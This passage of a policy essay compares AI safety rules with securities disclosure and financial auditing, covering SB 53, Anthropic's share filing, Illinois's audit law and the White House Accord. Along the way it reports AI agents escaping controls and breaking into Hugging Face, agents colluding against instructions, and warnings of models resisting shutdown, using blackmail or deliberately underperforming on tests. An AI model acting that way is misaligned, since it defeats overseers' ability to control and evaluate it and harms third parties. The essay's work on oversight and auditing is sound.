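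This would keep private organisations away from the most coercive decisions, and each agency would already know something about its subject. But it would spread a small number of experts across several organisations, and the Council on Foreign Relations considers talent the scarcest resource. Developers might also look for the most lenient body, as underwriters looked for the most lenient rating agency, so Cato wants a common minimum standard.

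A bigger difficulty is that some dangers aren't any existing agency's responsibility. The cybersecurity body could study the hacking in the Hugging Face break-in, but it is less obvious who would investigate why OpenAI's agents had started working together against their instructions.

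## Public disclosure: California's SB 53 and the Anthropic share offering

Bank examiners, New York's DIGIT office and a FINRA for AI would collect safety information mainly for professionals, while securities law makes companies publish information for anyone to use. California did something similar for AI in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Later that year, Anthropic came under the securities rules when it offered shares to the public.

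### How disclosure works for investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on a form called an S-1. SEC rules require it to include audited accounts, a description of the business, executives' pay, and "risk factors", the important reasons the investment might go wrong. Because every company answers the same questions, investors can compare them. SEC staff check that the answers look complete, but they don't judge whether the shares are a good buy.

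Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable to investors for a material falsehood in its registration statement, even if it made an honest mistake. It is also liable for leaving out a fact if the omission makes the rest of the statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

The system also relies on investors to act on what they read. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts. An analyst who learns this may lower her estimate of the company's value. If enough investors agree, Anthropic gets less money for each share it sells, which gives it a reason to find more customers. Most shareholders don't need to read the filing themselves, because the people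 who did read it set the price.

### Does it work?

In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen tested how mandatory disclosure affects shareholders' returns. Companies listed on stock exchanges had been required to file regular reports since the 1930s, but companies whose shares traded privately between dealers were exempt until 1964, when Congress extended the rules to the larger ones. From when the extension was first proposed until it took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5 to 22.1 percentage points more than shares in similar listed companies. They also gained about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

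Investors evidently thought the rules were worth having, probably because managers would find it harder to enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. The economists couldn't tell how much of the gain came from insiders' losses. They also measured only shareholders' gains, so the study can't show whether disclosure protects anyone else.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. They say it works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and readers notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Each new disclosure also competes with existing ones for readers' attention. Their main examples involve ordinary consumers. For instance, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and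 found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

Investors can rely on analysts, so the criticism is weaker for securities. But much AI disclosure concerns harm to third parties, and the most relevant evidence on that comes from mining. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Liu and Mark Maffett compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, although the same records were already public on a government website. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

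This is encouraging, but mining had advantages that AI lacks. Government inspectors were already visiting the mines and counting violations in a standard way. For disclosure to do as much for AI, companies would have to publish information that readers can compare. Someone would have to read it and be able to act on it, and companies would have to face heavy penalties for lying.

### What SB 53 requires

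SB 53 is a cut-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill, also by State Senator Scott Wiener, included third-party audits. California State Assembly staff described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. SB 53 uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as New York's RAISE Act.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework explains how the company assesses catastrophic risk, which thresholds it uses, what precautions it takes when a model reaches them, and how it incorporates national and international standards. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, the company must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, its limitations, and the results of the company's risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter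 version of this report.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing but can't check whether the redaction was justified.

Incident reports go privately to the California Office of Emergency Services. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office also receives large developers' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

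SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take a concern about catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal officials, or certain people within the company, and can sue if the company retaliates. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so the law might not protect an employee who raised a concern with one. Securities law goes further by paying informants 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects in large cases.

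The two kinds of disclosure compare roughly like this:

| | Securities law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Investors | The public and state officials |
| Who decides how to measure things | Common accounting rules, for the accounts | Mostly the developer |
| Outside check | An auditor, for the accounts | None required |
| News of a serious event | Public, often within four business days | Confidential, usually within 15 days |
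| Who can sue over a false statement | The government and investors | The state attorney general |
| What a false statement can cost | Potentially billions in damages to investors | Up to $1 million per violation |

### The law's first year

Anthropic published its framework under the law in December 2025, shortly before the duties began. The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high". The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was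 ambiguous.

Outsiders could make this complaint only because OpenAI had published its framework. But OpenAI also wrote the promise they were trying to enforce, and few actions clearly violate a vague promise.

The law did less well with the year's most important incident, the Hugging Face break-in. State officials said it fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar break-outs, which didn't trigger the law either. Most of SB 53's incident categories, like New York's, require that someone has been harmed, so DIGIT may also hear about near misses only from companies that choose to report them.

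In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for potentially serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face case but might miss a model that escaped its controls without stealing anything.

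Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor. By June, Amodei was saying that transparency alone was no longer enough.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages were about risk. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, calculated that an earlier draft had 80 pages on risk in a main text of 261, while SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to it.

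Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misused it or let it operate too autonomously. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep running. Flaws could also pass from one generation of models to the next as Claude helps build its successors, and might be hard to find and fix.

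In the September draft, Anthropic also wrote that a model's awareness of being tested created "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that some abilities might be discovered only after release, once they had caused a serious incident. These admissions matter to anyone who relies on the company's published test results, whether or not they own its shares.

The company included real events as well as possible ones. It cited cybersecurity incidents from 2026 to show how autonomous AI can produce unintended results. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that the company also described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets in 2025, succeeding in a few cases. Securities law gives companies a strong reason to include such examples. In 2023 a federal appeals court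 in San Francisco let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that *could* happen when it already had.

Anthropic warned that it could suffer from another company's mistakes. A serious incident involving any frontier model might damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

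It's unclear how much of this is new to investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the filing repetitive and thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Wang and Soni note that the September draft gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had separately published a partial figure, which showed that safety projects took up roughly 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July.

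Long risk sections are a common problem. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017) that the typical American annual report roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, to nearly 50,000 words. Nearly all the growth came from three subjects, one of them risk factors, and the reports also became more repetitive and harder to read. In 2016, Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how specific companies' risk factors were by the share of words that were names, places, dates or amounts. When the risk factors were more specific, share prices reacted more to them and analysts were better able to judge a company's risk. By that standard, the passage on the Chinese hacking campaign is probably more useful to a reader than several pages on what AI might do.

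### Harm to people who don't own shares

The legal reason for telling investors about harm to others is that the harm could cost the company money. Anthropic repeatedly described a public danger and then added that it could hurt the business. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* points out that the company acknowledged that users' mental health could be affected and that children might be particularly vulnerable to harmful content. Securities law has no general rule requiring a company to report such harm if it is too small to matter to investors.

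Suppose an AI model does $5 million of damage to a rural hospital's computers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so the damage would equal about 0.03% of that. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that investors don't need to know. That conclusion would change if the incident seemed likely to bring new regulation or drive away large customers, which is why the Hugging Face break-in could matter to investors even though the damage was minor.

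Since 2023, companies with publicly traded shares have also had to report material cybersecurity incidents within four business days of deciding that they are material. But the SEC defines these incidents in terms of threats to the company's own systems and the information on them. The rule might not apply if a company's model broke into someone else's network without affecting the company's own data.

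A very large disaster creates the opposite problem. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much damage the company does. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm to the world is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $10 billion. Even a perfectly informed share price would therefore reflect at most a tenth of the danger. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so insurance can't easily fill the gap. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform equally badly if AI killed everyone, so that risk gives investors no financial reason to choose one over the other.

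Congress could require companies to disclose AI incidents in their public reports, as it did for mine safety. They would have to disclose an incident even when the harm was too small to matter to investors. But the rule would not cover private companies, which don't file these reports, and OpenAI was still private when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Can readers compare the companies?

They can't easily do so now. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and tests, so one company's "high" risk may be another's "moderate". Outsiders have built a common scale for openness, but not for safety. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators, from the data they train on to how they monitor a model after release.

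The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the latest edition, published in December 2025, which is close to the 2023 average of 37. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that companies reveal least about their training data, the computing power they use for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

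Some of the fall is due to changes in the index. The researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The change in which companies were scored can't explain the drops at Meta and Mistral, though the stricter indicators may explain part of them. The scores also predate SB 53, and the law doesn't require companies to publish much of what the index measures, such as their sources of training data. A better score next time would be weak evidence that the law was working.

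A more useful law would require every developer to report a few standard figures. One could be the number of times each quarter that the company lost control of an AI agent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI admitted to him that this had happened more than 80 times during testing. Without a common definition, nobody can tell whether that is better or worse than at Anthropic or Google. A company could also look worse because it searches harder for problems, so each company would need to describe how it monitors its agents.

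### Who reads it, and what can they do?

Few investors read even ordinary company reports. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald used the SEC's server records to show in 2017 that investors requested the average company's annual report only about 28 times immediately after its publication. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, shows that when a company substantially changed the wording of its reports, its shares reacted little on the day the report appeared but tended to do worse over the following months, as investors slowly acted on the information. Changes in the risk section were especially informative.

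Anthropic's filing attracted far more attention than an average report. According to the Associated Press, the company sold about $81 billion of shares on November 19, and the price rose 17% on the first day. The filing's warnings didn't prevent a successful sale, although the shares might have sold for more without them.

Shareholders who wanted a more cautious company would have little power to get one. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. These shareholders could sell, but other investors may want the company to be less cautious. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay releases or limit what Anthropic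 earns from its best models. Better disclosure could therefore increase the pressure to take risks.

The frameworks that SB 53 requires AI companies to publish have a different audience. Researchers can look for gaps in them, business customers can choose a more careful supplier, and employees can notice when their company breaks a promise. A hospital that has never used a company's products can't do much with its framework except improve its own defences.

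### Who punishes false statements

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If Anthropic made the same false statement in its prospectus and the shares collapsed when the truth came out, investors could in principle claim up to the $81 billion they had paid. They would recover much less if the company proved that something else had caused most of the fall. The gap would still be very large, which gives a company's lawyers a good reason to check a prospectus more carefully than a safety report.

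The SEC has already punished companies for false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 after claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders, had concealed how much of the work human workers did. Three months later the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million, alleging that contract workers had been making purchases that customers and investors thought were automated.

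In all these cases, the alleged lie made the technology sound better than it was. An understatement of danger is harder to prove, because even the developer may not know how dangerous its model is. An investigator would need internal test results and messages to show that the company didn't believe what it said in public.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, may be collecting evidence of this kind. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation that began that summer, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the company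 and seek penalties if the company violates that order. By early December the FTC hadn't announced any finding against either company.

California went to court first, when Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

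OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab had found, and that it had published detailed reports on the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court order to change how it tests models or give up profits would matter much more.

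### Disclosure as a record for later laws

Disclosure can be useful even if ordinary people never read it, which is a good reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider. Legislators need to know about incidents to write sensible rules about them, and courts can hold a company only to promises it has made. OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face break-in prompted the AI Kill Switch Act and showed California where SB 53 fell short. Bonta's complaint relies heavily on the company's earlier safety assurances. SB 53 also requires California's technology department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers.

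Starting with disclosure still has drawbacks. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers like it partly because it is cheap and lets them appear to have solved a problem, which can delay stronger measures. The record will also be incomplete if companies can choose which near misses to reveal. OpenAI published more about Hugging Face than any law required, and four months later the state was using some of its publications against it in court. That may be fair, but another company's lawyers could conclude that saying nothing is safer. Requiring companies to report near misses would remove that choice, provided somebody could check whether the reports were complete.

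## Independent audits: Illinois's SB 315 and the White House Accord

Outsiders can rely on a company's account of its own near misses only if someone independent has checked it. Since the 1930s, Congress has required companies that sell securities to the public to have independent accountants check their financial statements. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and in September six AI companies promised the White House they would hire auditors too.

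### What a financial audit establishes

A public company pays its own auditor, usually one of four large accounting firms. Managers prepare the accounts, and the auditor checks them against a detailed rulebook known in the United States as generally accepted accounting principles.

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its customers owe it $40 million. An auditor can ask a sample of those customers what they owe, look for their later payments in the bank records, and check that the goods left the warehouse. The auditor also examines internal controls, the routines that prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that nobody may both approve an invoice and pay it. If the controls are good, the auditor can test fewer transactions.

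The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair "in all material respects". This opinion provides what accountants call reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. A review is cheaper and provides only limited assurance, meaning roughly that the accountant asked questions, compared some figures and noticed nothing wrong. Neither is an assessment of how well the company is run.

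The energy company Enron showed how badly an audit could fail. It kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts for years before Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its Enron work.

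Another huge fraud, at the telephone company WorldCom, came to light the next summer. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made these changes:

- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit under the SEC, now sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. Before 2002 the profession had mostly policed itself.
- Independent directors, instead of managers, choose and oversee the auditor.
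- Auditors can't keep a client's books or design its financial systems, and the partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years.
- The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts. Knowingly signing a false certificate can mean prison.
- Managers must assess the company's financial controls every year. At larger companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion on them.

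### How good the audits are

In 46% of the audits that PCAOB inspectors examined in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, when it was about 20% at the four largest firms. These numbers make auditing look somewhat worse than it is, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. But these failures occurred in an old profession with settled standards and a dedicated inspector, and AI auditors will start without either.

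Inspection seems to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Some of their governments had refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors the inspectors could visit were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less.

The controls rules have costs, however. Peter Iliev (2010) measured their effects using a cutoff that let the smallest companies postpone compliance. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but overall the rules reduced the market value of small companies. That is a reason to exempt small AI developers, but a much weaker reason to exempt a company with billions in revenue.

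### Who pays the auditor

Sarbanes-Oxley left the most obvious conflict of interest in place, because companies still pay their own auditors. The credit rating agencies had the same conflict before 2008. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. That doesn't prove the fees were to blame, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country.

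An older change in how agencies charged gives better evidence. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher at first. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, in 1974, its ratings rose to about the same level. The increase was mainly in bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality, where an agency had the most to gain from rating generously.

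The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their emissions for the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomised trial with 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

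Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund.

A state could copy most of this for AI. It could charge each developer a fee, choose the auditor, pay the auditor a fixed price and have another team repeat part of the work. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations are qualified to audit a frontier developer and several of them already work with such a developer. Rechecking would also be harder than it is for smoke from a chimney, because a model may behave differently each time it is tested, but another team could at least reread the same logs.

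### What Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law has much in common with those of California and New York, and it uses the same thresholds as New York for computing power and revenue. Its audit rule begins in January 2028. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks.

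The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version printed before final passage, prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits making the auditor's pay depend on its findings. The auditor must have, or hire, people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the rules on audits don't limit how many years the two can work together or stop the auditor from selling the developer other services.

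Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can require them to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a critical conclusion months later.

The auditor's report has to cover:

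- whether the company has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material departures
- how well its internal controls work, and whether the senior people in charge have real authority
- how the auditor reached its conclusions and what information it saw
- who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest they had

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The company therefore decides what to redact, and the officials who enforce the law may have to trust that the redactions were necessary, whereas bank examiners can demand almost any record.

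The audit rules don't require the company to follow the auditor's recommendations. But breaking the law can bring penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a signed report of non-compliance would be useful evidence for the attorney general.

New York City's experience suggests that officials will have to check whether the audits happen at all. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look up 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software and don't have to tell anyone if they conclude it doesn't,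 so the researchers couldn't distinguish lawbreakers from exempt employers. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's own staff found 17 among the same companies.

Illinois will probably do better because its law covers only a handful of well-known companies, so people will notice if one doesn't publish a report. It will be harder to tell whether the reports are any good.

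### Following a procedure and being safe

Under SB 315, auditors mostly check whether a company kept its promises. Suppose a company's framework requires it to test every new model for hacking ability, get the head of safety to approve the release, and add monitoring if the model scores above 60%. An auditor can find the test results, compare their date with the release date, and confirm that the head of safety signed off. If the model scored 58% and the company released it without added monitoring, the auditor should report that the company complied.

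That finding is weak evidence of whether the release was safe. The test may have measured the wrong skill, the model may have deliberately underperformed, and the 60% threshold may have been badly chosen. Financial auditors face fewer such questions because accounting rules already specify how to count a debt. They also have rules of thumb for when an error is large enough to matter, often around 5% of profit before tax. AI auditors have no agreed threshold for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

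Even with an agreed limit, testing could rarely show that a model stays below it. Imagine that an auditor tries 500 times to get forbidden help from a model and fails every time. She can work out the highest success rate, *p*, that would still give a run of 500 failures a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.006

She can then be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.6%. If people make 100,000 similar attempts after the release, up to 600 of them could still succeed. The calculation assumes that those people are no cleverer than the auditor, and it doesn't account for real attackers sharing methods that work.

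Procedural audits can still be valuable. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an auditor could have asked who at OpenAI was responsible for following up on strange traffic and how quickly they had to act. An auditor could also have independently assessed whether the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke OpenAI's own framework. But readers may mistake a clean report on a company's procedures for a finding that its models are safe.

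### Four levels of assurance

One way to avoid this confusion is for auditors to state how much confidence a report deserves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the audit can support | Is it possible yet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about particular systems, which rely heavily on what the company provides | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
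| 2 | A view of risks across the company, based on more non-public information and less on the company's word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Stronger conclusions that take fewer assumptions for granted | No |
| 4 | Confidence that the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

The fourth level has a precedent in finance. Financial auditors already have to plan their work so that they have a reasonable chance of catching a material fraud by managers, although they often miss one. AI auditors can't yet offer even a reasonable chance of catching comparable deception.

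The levels are one of eight design principles. Under the proposal, auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI, a much wider scope than the catastrophic risks in Illinois's law. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage without being released and because bad decisions by managers are also a risk. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, and to follow a standard process that lets the company correct factual errors. The reports would have a standard structure, and the full version would go to the board and sometimes to regulators.

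The auditor's access would depend on how much assurance the audit is meant to give. It could include the inner workings of a model, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise it for them. Summaries would prevent many disputes about trade secrets, but the auditor would have to trust the summarising system, which is a problem if the company under audit built it.

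Annual accounts cover a year that has ended, but an AI developer can change a model the day after the auditor signs off. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each audit conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when they change. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, return after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for the fastest-changing systems. SB 315's annual report would track changes far less closely.

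To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. The proposal treats finding another way to pay auditors as urgent. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

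Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and more auditing could mean more work for them. The call for an overseer is more credible because an overseer would restrict these contributors' own employers. But their affiliations are also a reason not to let evaluators design the overseer by themselves.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may check whether AI companies' controls comply with state law. They can't evaluate their own earlier work, and they can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible at the company for what is being audited within the past 12 months. Auditors with proven expertise can also apply for a higher, voluntary status as independent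 verification organisations.

Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors. California doesn't require any AI developer to have an audit, but encourages audits by offering legal protection. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, a court may treat an audit under the new scheme as relevant, though not conclusive. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was setting up its own system before national and international standards were ready. The group is right that the standards are immature, but a register and a ban on auditing one's own work don't depend on those standards. Such rules are also easier to impose before a large auditing industry exists to oppose them.

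### Three lines of defence in a bank

An outside auditor visits from time to time, so most checking has to happen inside the company. Banks usually organise it into three lines of defence. The first line is the people who take risks, such as traders and loan officers, and they must keep those risks within limits. The second is the risk managers and compliance staff, who set the limits and check that the first line stays within them. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board, so that the managers they criticise can't easily silence them. External auditors and bank examiners are outside all three.

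Jonas Schuett, who was lead author on *From Principles to Rules*, suggested in 2023 that AI developers adopt this model. It would make clear who is responsible for each risk and give the board a source of information independent of the chief executive.

The model has a mixed record in banking, and it doesn't help much if the second line can't stop the first. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on complex credit bets. Senate investigators later found that the bank's warning systems had worked, recording more than 330 breaches of risk limits in the first four months of that year. Managers had mostly ignored the breaches, explained them away or raised the limits. In 2013 Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security".

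### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text.

It sets out four "layers of controls and audits". Each company will have "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models" during training and after release. These must cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", evidently a response to the summer's break-ins. An internal team will make sure the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess the same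 thing. An independent board committee will oversee the work and receive everyone's reports.

The controls correspond to a bank's first line, but the internal team combines parts of the second and third. The Accord requires it both to check the controls and to get faults repaired. In a bank, internal auditors normally leave repairs to others so that they don't have to judge their own work. The Accord also doesn't give anyone inside the company the risk manager's job of setting limits that the engineers can't change. The board committee is the strongest part of the design, provided its members understand the reports and are willing to delay a profitable release.

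This is how the Accord's outside audits compare with the others:

| | US financial audit | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Independent directors | The developer | The developer |
| What the auditor checks | The accounts and, at larger companies, financial controls | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | Whether safety controls work |
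| Main yardstick | Detailed accounting rules | Largely the developer's own framework | Standards the companies are still developing |
| Who inspects the auditor | The PCAOB | No one | No one |
| Who gets the report | Anyone can read the opinion | The public and state officials, with redactions | The board committee |
| Penalty for having no audit | SEC action and possible loss of the stock market listing | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None in the Accord |

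The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Accord's text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the Biden administration obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023. The firm also warns that the companies' regular meetings to agree on standards could raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

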